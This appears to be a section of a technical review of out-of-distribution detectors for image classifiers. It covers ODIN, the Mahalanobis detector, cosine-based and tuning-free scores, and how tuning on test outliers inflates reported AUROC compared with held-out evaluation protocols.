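Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, choose ODIN's step size without any outliers, real or artificial. They fix the temperature at 1000, since Liang and colleagues had found little benefit from going higher. They then choose the step size that gives ID validation images the highest total score,

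$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in \text{ID}} S(\tilde{x}_\varepsilon),$$

where $\tilde{x}_\varepsilon$ is the image after a step of size $\varepsilon$. A small step raises the score, but a step that is too large overshoots and lowers it again, so the best value often lies in between. They try six values, each twice the one before, from 0.0025 to 0.08. Because the true maximum may lie between two of these values, they suggest halving the chosen one to avoid overshooting.

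The rule relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that the input step tends to raise ID scores more than outlier scores. Hsu and colleagues therefore argue that a step with a large effect on ID images should separate the two groups well. But the formula doesn't use outlier scores, so it can't be used to tell when this fails. Suppose three step sizes give ID images average scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.92, and outliers average scores of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.72. The rule selects the second step size, where the gap between the averages is 0.09, compared with 0.20 for the other two. The six values also don't include zero, so the rule can never turn the input step off, even though turning it off was best for LSUN crop with Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers.

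The results depend heavily on the classifier. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN with these settings beat the maximum softmax probability on all eight outlier datasets, and it raised AUROC on TinyImageNet resize from 76.4% to 91.1%. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN did worse than the maximum softmax probability on all five TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN datasets.

For the Mahalanobis detector, Hsu and colleagues used the same rule for the step size and weighted every layer equally. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with SVHN as the outliers, the detector reached 98.0%, compared with 98.1% when Lee and colleagues tuned it for each test dataset. On CIFAR-100 the gap was much larger, at 89.9% compared with 97.2%. Lee and colleagues used their own networks, so tuning may not account for all of the difference.

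New classes in a familiar style were the hardest case. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of objects and used photographs of 172 other kinds as outliers. The maximum softmax probability, which has no settings to tune, reached 75.1%, compared with 69.9% for ODIN and 53.6% for the Mahalanobis detector, so it would have been better not to use the tuned detectors here.

### Detectors with nothing to tune

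Some detectors avoid calibration by design. Techapanurak and colleagues replace a classifier's last layer with one that compares directions. For each class $i$ with weight vector $w_i$, it computes the cosine of the angle between that vector and the image's features,

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{w_i^\top h(x)}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}.$$

The detector uses the largest of these cosines as its score. It needs one pass through the network and has no temperature, step size or layer weights.

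Training does need a scale, because cosines lie between −1 and 1, and with ten classes a softmax over them could never give any class more than about 45%. The network therefore multiplies the cosines by a factor $s$ before the softmax. Setting $s$ by hand makes it another hyperparameter. With TinyImageNet resize as the outliers, the best AUROC among the four values tried came from $s = 32$ for CIFAR-10 (96.53%) and $s = 64$ for CIFAR-100 (95.66%). Using 64 for CIFAR-10 lowered its AUROC to 87.06%.

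Techapanurak and colleagues let the network predict the factor for each image with

$$s = \exp\big\{\mathrm{BN}(w_s^\top h(x) + b_s)\big\},$$

where BN is batch normalisation, which standardises the values within a batch, and training determines $w_s$ and $b_s$ along with the other weights. On its own, this gave 95.16% for CIFAR-10 and 91.30% for CIFAR-100, less than the best fixed factors. The results rose to 97.66% and 95.84% when they also switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the last layer.

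However, the classifier has to be trained with the new layer, and its accuracy falls a little. On CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet's accuracy dropped from 81.04% to 78.53%. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary network for classification and using the new one only as a detector, but then both networks have to process every image.

Outliers can influence a detector's design even when it has no settings for the user to choose. Techapanurak and colleagues, for example, switched off weight decay in the last layer because they found that this improved detection. They probably made this choice after seeing results on outliers. Testing such a detector on datasets that weren't used to design it would address this concern.

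Several detectors have no settings to tune and need no retraining. RMDS++, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, scales the features to unit length and compares an image's distance to the nearest class with its distance to the training data as a whole. In Pasarkar and Dieng's ImageNet tests, its average AUROC over three networks was 86.83%, second only to their own detector. It beat the seven competitors they had tuned on noise, though some of those might have done better if tuned on real outliers.

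### When to use a substitute

For a detector with several settings, a clean, varied set of real outliers is usually a better choice than held-out classes. VRA and PLF did better with real outliers on most of the far-OOD comparisons above, though the shared sources may exaggerate the difference.

Held-out classes make more sense when the expected outliers are new classes from the same source. Suppose a classifier identifies beetles in photographs from insect traps, and the likely outliers are species it hasn't learned. Calibrating on general web photographs could favour settings that respond to the different cameras and backgrounds. Holding out some of the known species gives outliers much closer to the expected ones. The near-OOD results on ImageNet also support this, though the gains there were small.

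Someone who can't retrain the classifier could take a detector that has only one setting and tune it twice, once on adversarial images and once on noise. If both give similar values, the choice between them hardly matters. If the values are very different, one can't reliably tell which is better without real outliers, and a detector such as RMDS++ or the maximum softmax probability is probably safer.

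## How rankings and reported scores change

A detector's score usually falls when researchers stop tuning it on the test outliers, but its rank may stay the same because competing detectors' scores fall too. Lee and colleagues showed this most clearly in 2018, when they repeated their main comparison and changed only the images used for tuning.

### The same detectors tuned on adversarial images

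Lee and colleagues scored ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector twice on the same networks and test images, for 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset. They tuned both detectors first on images from the same dataset as the test outliers, then on ID images altered with the fast gradient sign method.

The table shows six of the combinations and the average of all 18. Each figure is a detection rate, the percentage of outliers a detector detects when it accepts 95% of ID images. This equals 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better.

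| Network, ID data, outliers | Maximum softmax | ODIN, test outliers | ODIN, adversarial | Mahalanobis, test outliers | Mahalanobis, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, LSUN | 66.6 | 96.2 | 92.9 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
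| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, LSUN | 16.7 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| ResNet, SVHN, LSUN | 74.3 | 77.3 | 76.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 48.1 | 72.0 | 60.9 | 94.7 | 86.2 |

The largest losses occur when the ResNet is trained on CIFAR-100 and the outliers come from SVHN. ODIN's detection rate drops from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% for maximum softmax probability. The Mahalanobis detector loses more than half of its detection rate but still ranks first. In the last three combinations, neither detector's rate changes by more than about three points.

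The ranking is much more stable than the scores. The Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN in all 18 combinations with either kind of tuning. ODIN beats the maximum softmax probability in all 18 when tuned on the test outliers and in 14 when tuned on adversarial images. In three of the other four, the two detectors have identical results on every measure, probably because the search chose a temperature of 1 and a step size of 0, which make ODIN equivalent to the maximum softmax probability.

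ODIN's average lead over the maximum softmax probability shrinks from 24 points to 13, while the Mahalanobis detector's lead over ODIN grows from 23 points to 25. With per-test tuning, the Mahalanobis detector already catches over 90% of the outliers in 16 of the 18 combinations, so tuning could not raise its score much further, even though its layer weights can adapt closely to the test outliers.

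Lee and colleagues say that their detector, tuned on adversarial images, outperforms even ODIN tuned on the test outliers. Measured by detection rate, it does so in 15 of the 18 combinations, and the three exceptions all have SVHN as the outliers.

Rankings also depend on the measure. On the ResNet trained on SVHN, with LSUN as the outliers, ODIN tuned on LSUN has a better detection rate than the maximum softmax probability but a worse AUROC (89.4% against 91.6%). The same happens in three other combinations, perhaps because Lee and colleagues selected ODIN's settings by detection rate. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, again with LSUN, adversarial tuning cuts the Mahalanobis detector's lead over ODIN from 12.6 to 0.4 points of AUROC, but the Mahalanobis detector still leads by 25 points in detection rate.

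This comparison isolates the effect of the tuning images, but it uses adversarial images rather than a shared set of natural outliers. The losses might be smaller or larger with a varied set of real outliers.

### One calibration on Tiny Images

Meinke and Hein used real outliers, calibrating every method once on 80 Million Tiny Images. The table gives each method's AUROC in percent for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. To make "smoothed noise", they shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 test images, then blurred the images and stretched their brightness to the full range.

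| Outliers | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Outlier Exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8 | 96.7 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 91.9 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.5 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| Smoothed noise | 96.5 | 97.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| Uniform noise | 96.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

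The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN in every one of Lee and colleagues' combinations, but with shared calibration it scores below the maximum softmax probability on five of the six datasets. ODIN scores above the maximum softmax probability on all six, though only by one point on average. Outlier Exposure and CCU score highest on all four photograph datasets.

ODIN beats the maximum softmax probability in 25 of the 28 combinations across all five ID datasets, and the Mahalanobis detector does so in 14. ODIN beats the Mahalanobis detector in 15, loses to it in 12, and ties with it in one.

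Meinke and Hein give two possible reasons for the weak Mahalanobis results behind this reversal. They calibrated once instead of on each test dataset, and they used only the penultimate layer instead of a weighted sum of several layers. The fairer calibration may therefore not explain the whole reversal.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the missing layers are not the main reason for Meinke and Hein's lower score, at least for SVHN. Using only the penultimate layer, Lee and colleagues' detector reached 98.30% with a step size tuned on SVHN and 93.92% with no input step. Meinke and Hein's 91.5% is lower than both. If the networks were comparable, an unsuitable step size would be the most likely explanation, since Meinke and Hein found the CIFAR-10 results very sensitive to it.

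But the networks are not comparable. Against SVHN, the maximum softmax probability reaches 95.8% on Meinke and Hein's 18-layer ResNet and only 89.9% on Lee and colleagues' 34-layer one, so Meinke and Hein compared the Mahalanobis detector with a much stronger baseline.

The CIFAR-100 row also suggests that the network affected the result. CIFAR-100 is a subset of Tiny Images, so a step size chosen on Tiny Images should suit it fairly well, but the Mahalanobis detector is still 4.5 points behind the maximum softmax probability. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues ran a one-layer Mahalanobis detector with no input step on their own 34-layer ResNet. It beat the maximum softmax probability on the same two datasets, 89.7% to 86.7%. The calibration and the network probably both contributed to Meinke and Hein's reversal, but their table doesn't separate the two effects.

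Outlier Exposure and CCU trained on Tiny Images, but their results don't affect the comparison among ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and the maximum softmax probability, which all used a classifier trained without outliers.

Tuning ODIN on each test dataset can hide the kinds of images on which it fails. For the classifier trained on SVHN, ODIN reached 82.7% with smoothed noise as the outliers, compared with 96.4% for the maximum softmax probability. ODIN was ahead on the other five outlier datasets, but only by 0.3 to 1.1 points, so the noise result puts it behind on average. If Meinke and Hein had tuned ODIN on the noise, using a grid like Liang and colleagues', the search could have turned off both the temperature and the input step. ODIN would then have been identical to the maximum softmax probability and scored about 96.4%.

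### Tuning on the other outlier datasets

Techapanurak and colleagues kept the networks the same and used real outliers, which makes their comparison more informative about shared calibration sets. They adapted the "less biased" evaluation proposed by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little. Techapanurak and colleagues tuned each detector on one outlier dataset, tested it on all the others, and repeated this with every dataset as the tuning set. They trained each network five times.

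The detailed results are in the *Supplementary Material to “Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity”*, which belongs to a later version of their paper. Each row of these results must be a test dataset, averaged over the tuning datasets, although the 2019 version wrongly describes each row as a tuning dataset. The maximum softmax probability depends only on the test dataset, and its figures match those in the per-test table row for row.

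The next table averages those rows over 11 outlier datasets for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100, excluding uniform noise and the cropped images that have a black frame. The figures are AUROC in percent. The last column shows Techapanurak and colleagues' own detector, which has no settings but needs a specially trained classifier.

| Network, ID data | Maximum softmax | ODIN, per-test | ODIN, other datasets | Mahalanobis, per-test | Mahalanobis, other datasets | Mahalanobis, adversarial | Cosine |
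|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 98.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.7 | 91.3 | 85.5 | 93.5 | 73.2 | 90.4 | 96.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.3 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 96.6 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 95.3 |

With per-test tuning, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector beat the maximum softmax probability in all four rows. When Techapanurak and colleagues tuned them on other datasets, the Mahalanobis detector scored below the maximum softmax probability on both DenseNets. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, its score was 20 points lower than with per-test tuning. ODIN's scores dropped less, but it no longer beat the maximum softmax probability on the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

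Without per-test tuning, the ranking of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector reverses on one network and mostly holds on the other. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN on eight of 12 datasets (counting uniform noise) with per-test tuning, but on only one without it. On the Wide ResNet trained on the same images, it wins on all 12 with per-test tuning and on 11 without it.

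Whether the Mahalanobis detector beats the cosine detector on the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 also depends on the calibration. The Mahalanobis detector leads by 1.3 points with tuning on each test dataset and trails by 8.3 points without it. This comparison is less controlled because the two detectors use different classifiers.

Averages also hide how poorly a detector can perform with a particular tuning set. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the test outliers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC has a mean of 82.9% and a standard deviation of 27.9 points. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, a standard deviation that large is possible with this mean only if some results are below 50%. In those cases, the detector gave house numbers higher scores than CIFAR-10 photographs more often than not.

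These figures probably overstate the loss from a well-chosen shared set. The average gives noise and handwritten digits the same weight as photographs, although few people would calibrate on digits if they expected photographs. It also includes no calibration sets that mix several datasets. The results therefore describe the risk of calibrating on one narrow dataset that happens to be available.

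Tuning on adversarial images worked better than this for the Mahalanobis detector in three of the four rows. The supplement still calls the results unstable, because the detector did well on some datasets and poorly on others. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 98.8% against shrunken LSUN images but 77.2% against photographs of food. The AUROC on cropped LSUN images was 73.2% with the black frame and 91.5% without it, which is surprising because the frame should make outliers easier to recognise.

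The supplement also covers the detector that combines several networks, each with different classes left out. Its inventors tuned it once, on iSUN, so it already had a shared calibration set. Techapanurak and colleagues ran its public code and compared it with the average of five cosine networks. For Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, the leave-out detector scored higher on shrunken LSUN images (97.98% against 95.97%) and slightly higher on shrunken TinyImageNet images (96.89% against 96.64%). On SVHN it scored only 76.30%, against 98.20% for the cosine average.

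The leave-out detector also led on MNIST's handwritten digits (98.62% against 96.79%), which look nothing like iSUN's scenes, so its success was not limited to images similar to its tuning set. The comparison can't show whether calibrating on iSUN caused the failure on SVHN, because it includes no version of the detector tuned on SVHN, and the detector might have done poorly there with any settings.

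### Fixed settings on 16 pairs of datasets

Tajwar and colleagues asked whether any detector is consistently best without tuning on outliers. They formed 16 pairs from three ID datasets and seven OOD datasets, leaving out pairs that share many classes. All detectors used the same 34-layer ResNets, trained the same way.

They fixed ODIN's temperature at 1000 and its input step size at 0. For the Mahalanobis detector, they used only the penultimate layer and the same step size. They then repeated the comparison with tuning on each test dataset, trying 44 combinations of settings for ODIN and 11 step sizes for the Mahalanobis detector. For each pair, they kept the settings with the highest AUROC on that pair, without holding out any images to choose them.

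| Average AUROC over 16 pairs (%) | Fixed settings | Per-test tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| ODIN | 88.5 | 90.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.9 | 92.0 |

Tuning on each test dataset raises the scores of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector by just over two points each, so the Mahalanobis detector's lead hardly changes. It mainly changes the comparison with the maximum softmax probability. ODIN beats that baseline on 14 of the 16 pairs either way, but its average lead is 0.1 points with fixed settings and 2.4 points with tuned ones.

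With fixed settings, the Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN on 12 pairs. With per-test tuning, Tajwar and colleagues count 11, although the AUROCs they list give 12. The totals are stable, but the better detector changes on some pairs, in both directions. With SVHN as the outliers and a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector leads by 6.9 points with fixed settings and trails by 1.9 with per-test tuning. With the same outliers and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it trails by 0.6 points with fixed settings and leads by 2.5 with tuning.

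Dataset choice still explains most of the inconsistency. With fixed settings, the Mahalanobis detector scores from 8.4 points above ODIN, when photographs of celebrities are the outliers for CIFAR-10, to 3.2 points below it, when CIFAR-10 images are the outliers for CIFAR-100. A researcher could make either detector look better by selecting dataset pairs, without tuning anything.

Tajwar and colleagues also built two artificial two-dimensional datasets to show that such reversals can occur without tuning. They compared two detectors, one using the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier and the other using the distance to the nearest training point. In one dataset, the outliers lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so the softmax detector has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance detector reaches 100%.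 In the other dataset, the outliers lie near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points, and the softmax detector reaches 100% while the distance detector reaches 32.5%.

Calibration matters more when training data are scarce. Tajwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of each ID training set. The Mahalanobis detector beat the maximum softmax probability on only seven of the 16 pairs with fixed settings, but on ten with per-test tuning. POD, their own distance-based detector, which does not estimate a covariance matrix, beat the Mahalanobis detector on ten pairs with fixed settings and on six after they tuned the Mahalanobis detector.

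Training set size had an even larger effect on the comparison with ODIN. With fixed settings, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs when trained on all the data, but on three when trained on a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. The matrix has 131,328 distinct entries for the 512 features of Lee and colleagues' ResNet, while a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images.

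Their experiment can't show what a shared calibration set would do, because the fixed settings were chosen without using any outliers. It also leaves out the layer weights, the part of the Mahalanobis detector that can adapt most closely to the test outliers. Including them would probably have widened the gap between fixed and tuned scores.

Two of ODIN's tuned scores are also lower than they should be. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, tuned ODIN scores below the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-100 (85.8% against 86.7%) and on the celebrity photographs (72.5% against 74.3%). The search grid includes a temperature of 1 with no input step, which is the same as the maximum softmax probability, so the best setting can't score below it. ODIN's benefit from per-test tuning is therefore slightly larger than the table shows. The low scores may have arisen because the settings were chosen on one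 training run, while the reported scores are averages over three.

### Mahalanobis detectors since 2021

By 2021, researchers had found several cases in which the Mahalanobis detector performed worse than the maximum softmax probability, despite having more information about the training data. Tajwar and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues for cases where the outliers closely resemble the in-distribution data, and Huang and Li for ImageNet, which has many classes.

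Later versions changed the distance itself instead of looking for better calibration data. Kim and colleagues, reviewing this work in 2026, name two kinds of refinement: adding global information about the training data and scaling the features to unit length. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ (2025) uses the scaling. RMDS++ combines both. With $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, its score is

$$S(x) = (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0) \;-\; \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

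where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all training features, ignoring their classes. An unusual feature that is equally unusual under both distances largely cancels out.

The later detector has no step size or layer weights, so per-test tuning can't inflate its results. Those two additions accounted for much of the earlier detector's lead in Lee and colleagues' tables, and their settings transferred poorly to other outliers.

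The simpler version is competitive, as its second place in Pasarkar and Dieng's ImageNet tests of 2026 suggests.

Choosing a layer can reintroduce the calibration problem, as when Anthony and colleagues selected the best layer for each type of artefact. Always using the penultimate layer avoids that choice, but may miss outliers detectable at an earlier layer.

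## Holding out whole datasets to measure the inflation

Researchers can measure how much of the gain from tuning carries over to new outliers by fitting a detector on some outlier datasets and testing it on one left out of the fit. Techapanurak and colleagues did this for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. Such tests can also show which kinds of fit lose the most.

### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) introduced the idea as OD-test in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* Each run uses one in-distribution dataset and two outlier datasets.

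1. The method learns what it needs from ID training images. For ODIN, this means training a classifier.
2. It chooses its hyperparameters and threshold so that it separates ID validation images from the first outlier dataset as accurately as possible.
3. With everything fixed, it has to separate ID test images from the second outlier dataset.

The procedure runs once for every ordered pair of different outlier datasets. An ID dataset with eight compatible outlier datasets gives 8 × 7 = 56 runs, and the six ID datasets together give 308 runs per method. Using the same outlier dataset in steps 2 and 3 would bring back per-test tuning, which the paper calls a two-dataset evaluation.

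The six ID datasets are MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL10, which has larger photographs of ten kinds of objects. They also serve as outliers for one another, along with NotMNIST (letters) and two kinds of random noise. Shafaei and colleagues removed classes that two datasets share, such as the nine in both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

They tested 34 variants of about a dozen methods. Some methods, including ODIN and the maximum softmax probability, use the output of a classifier. Others compare an image with its nearest training images, measure how well an autoencoder can reconstruct it, or estimate its probability with the generative network PixelCNN++. The most flexible method is a network trained directly to distinguish ID images from images in the first outlier dataset.

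This binary classifier was nearly perfect on the two datasets it was trained on. On a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%. Half of the test images in each run are outliers, so guessing would give 50%. If the classifier still accepted almost all ID images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

A two-dataset evaluation would have put the binary classifier at or near the top. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little note in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019) that such an evaluation can therefore mislead people about which method is best and how good it is. In OD-test, ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but the methods' average accuracies there were only about 60% to 78%. On the small images of digits and clothing, simple nearest-neighbour comparisons did about as well as any other method. PixelCNN++ did worse than guessing in some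 settings.

These accuracies include a loss unrelated to hyperparameters, because OD-test also fits the threshold to the first outlier dataset. Suppose ID images score about 0.9, noise about 0.1, and photographs of unfamiliar objects about 0.6. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 separates the ID images from the noise perfectly. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all the photographs, and one of 0.8 would reject them all, although the AUROC is 100% in both cases. Even the maximum softmax probability, which has no hyperparameters, can lose accuracy this way. A threshold set on ID data alone would avoid the problem.

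### Fitting on several outlier datasets

OD-test fits each method on a single outlier dataset. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) used OD-test's code on medical images but often fitted each method on several. For a chest X-ray classifier, they divided unrelated images into 14 groups, of which nine were separate datasets and five were X-rays of other body parts. They fitted on three groups chosen at random and tested on the other 11.

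The ranking was almost the opposite of Shafaei and colleagues' ranking. A binary classifier had the best average accuracy, and Cao and colleagues recommend it as the default for medical images. They suspect it did well because three groups of outliers make it learn a more general boundary than one group does. In extra experiments on some of the methods and tasks, the gaps between the top four methods closed quickly as Cao and colleagues added fitting datasets.

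But the two binary classifiers are quite different. Shafaei and colleagues trained a whole network on the images, whereas Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the penultimate features of an existing network. The tasks differ too, and Cao and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking to their data and tasks. The five groups of body parts also come from a single collection, so a detector fitted on one group could be tested on images from the same collection.

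More variety didn't solve the hardest task, flagging chest X-rays that show a disease the classifier had not learned. When fitted on one disease and tested on three others, no method was significantly more accurate than guessing.

### Two protocols on the same test images

Lee and Kang's October 2026 study measures the loss more directly by keeping the test images the same and changing only the outliers used for the fit. It reports AUROC, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect the main results.

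They split each outlier dataset, and the ID images, into a fitting half and a testing half. They then fitted the detector twice for each target dataset $t$.

- In the within protocol, the fit uses the fitting half of the target dataset itself.
- In the hold-out protocol, the fit uses the fitting halves of all the other outlier datasets and nothing from the target.

Both versions score the same ID images and the same test half of the target. With $W(t)$ as the AUROC under the within protocol and $H(t)$ as the AUROC under the hold-out protocol, the inflation over $D$ datasets is

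$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_t \big(W(t)-H(t)\big).$$

The within protocol is per-test tuning with held-out images, so any inflation must come from traits that the images of a dataset share.

Lee and Kang tested 11 public networks trained on ImageNet on OpenOOD's five outlier datasets. They also trained six kinds of network on CIFAR-100, three times each, and tested them on six outlier datasets.

### A score with nothing to tune

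To judge whether a fit is worthwhile, one also needs to know how well a detector can do without any fitting. Lee and Kang built such a reference, called VarRatio. Let $d_c(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features, scaled to unit length, to the mean of class $c$. The score is

$$S(x) = \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x) \;-\; \log \min_c d_c(x),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_c$ is the variance over the classes. An ID image usually lies close to one class and much further from the others, so the variance is large and the smallest distance is small. With three classes and distances of 1, 9 and 11, the variance is 18.7 and the score is 2.9. An outlier at distances of 6, 7 and 8 has the same average distance, but its variance is only 0.67 and its score is −2.2.

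MahaVar, the one-constant detector that Lee and Kang also tuned on held-out classes, combines the same two quantities as $\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x) - \min_c d_c(x)$. The best $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying the features by $\lambda$ multiplies the distances by $\lambda^2$ and their variance by $\lambda^4$, so $\alpha$ must be multiplied by $\lambda^{-2}$ to keep the relative weight of the two terms the same. When Lee and Kang halved the scale, the best $\alpha$ should have quadrupled to 0.053, and they measured a median of 0.063. Multiplying the features by $\lambda$ only adds $2\log\lambda$ to every VarRatio score, which leaves the order of the images unchanged.

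VarRatio is a strong baseline. Its average AUROC was higher than that of the best of ten other detectors by 1.7 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, even though Lee and Kang tuned four of the ten on the test datasets. But on the two near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-100, VarRatio averaged 76.5%, while the maximum softmax probability averaged 78.1%.

Lee and Kang added an adjustable exponent and floor to the variance term and chose their values on the ImageNet test datasets. This raised the average by only 0.54 points, so the form of VarRatio is unlikely to be closely fitted to those datasets.

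### How much inflation each fit has

Lee and Kang compared increasingly flexible fits. The least flexible sets only MahaVar's single constant. The intermediate fits use 13 summary numbers per image, such as the distance to the nearest class, the energy score and the gap between the two largest logits. The most flexible fit uses all the penultimate features. The linear fits use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The table gives the inflation in AUROC points.

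| What is fitted | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One constant, tuned on the target | 0.52 | 1.53 |
| One constant, tuned on OpenOOD's calibration source | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary numbers | 1.94 | 4.80 |
| Small network on 13 summary numbers | 3.53 | 7.85 |
| Linear fit to all features | 7.26 | 19.82 |
| Small network on all features | 7.68 | 19.67 |

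Tuning one constant on the target dataset inflates the score on that dataset only slightly on average, though the inflation reached 2.0 points on one ImageNet network and 3.7 points on one CIFAR-100 network.

The row for OpenOOD's calibration source is the closest to using a shared calibration set. Lee and Kang tuned the constant once, on OpenImage-O for ImageNet and on TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100, and tested it on every dataset. From each resulting AUROC, they subtracted the AUROC obtained by tuning on all the other test datasets. OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet are also test datasets, so the row includes a little per-test tuning. For every other test dataset, both constants were tuned on outliers from other datasets. The near-zero differences therefore mainly show that tuning on one shared set worked about as well as tuning on several datasets together.

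The fits to all features lose by far the most. The next table shows the AUROC in percent that these numbers come from.

| Detector | ImageNet, fitted on target | ImageNet, fitted on others | CIFAR-100, fitted on target | CIFAR-100, fitted on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary numbers | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
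| Small network on all features | 99.09 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On unseen images from the dataset it was fitted on, the linear fit to all features beats VarRatio by 9.8 points on ImageNet and 13.7 points on CIFAR-100. Holding out the whole target dataset cuts its lead on ImageNet to 2.5 points, so about a quarter of that gain is real. On CIFAR-100, it then loses by 6.1 points. A researcher who ran only the first test would choose the linear fit over VarRatio on both benchmarks and would be wrong on CIFAR-100.

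On CIFAR-100, holding out the target dataset raises the FPR95 of the linear fit to all features (the share of outliers it accepts) from 26% to 80%, which is worse than VarRatio's 73%. On ImageNet, the linear fit's FPR95 rises from 5% to 35%, which is still better than VarRatio's 42%.

### The input matters more than the number of parameters

Lee and Kang tested on ImageNet whether the number of fitted parameters explains the inflation. They kept the 13 summary numbers as the input and fitted larger and larger networks to them. The inflation grew from 1.94 points with a 13-parameter linear fit to 3.55 points with a network of about 540,000 parameters. The held-out AUROC barely changed, falling from 90.15% to 89.81%, so the extra parameters improved the score only on the dataset used for the fit.

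Changing the input had a much larger effect. When Lee and Kang replaced the 13 summary numbers with 13 random combinations of the features, the fit still had 13 parameters, but its inflation was 10.92 points.

They attribute the difference to the features showing which class an image is nearest to, while the summary numbers describe only how far it is from that class. A fit on the features can learn that the outliers used for fitting tend to lie near particular classes, which helps identify that dataset but doesn't help much with others.

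Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, cat and truck, and a typical ID image is at a distance of 1 from its own class and 9 from the other two. Images in one outlier dataset are at a distance of 5 from truck and 9 from dog and cat, while those in another are at a distance of 5 from dog and 9 from cat and truck. A detector fitted on the first dataset could learn to flag images at an intermediate distance from truck, but that rule would not help with the second dataset. A detector that receives the distances sorted by size gets 5, 9 and 9 for both datasets, so it can only learn to flag images whose smallest distance is 5, which works for both.

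Lee and Kang ran this comparison on real networks. Each image's profile has 1,001 numbers for ImageNet and 101 for CIFAR-100, nearly all of them distances to the class means. They fitted one linear score to the numbers in a fixed class order and another to the same numbers sorted by size. The table gives AUROC in percent and the inflation in points.

| Profile | ImageNet, target | ImageNet, others | Inflation | CIFAR-100, target | CIFAR-100, others | Inflation |
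|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 98.44 | 90.11 | 8.33 | 92.95 | 76.12 | 16.83 |
| Sorted | 92.05 | 88.94 | 3.11 | 86.85 | 80.02 | 6.83 |

The unsorted profile had more inflation on all 17 kinds of network. Both fits have the same number of parameters and use the same numbers, so only the information about classes can explain the difference.

But sorting leaves more than a third of the inflation, so knowing which class is which is the largest cause Lee and Kang identified, but not the only one. Outlier datasets also differ in how far they lie from the ID data and how evenly, and a fit can adapt to these differences even when the classes are hidden.

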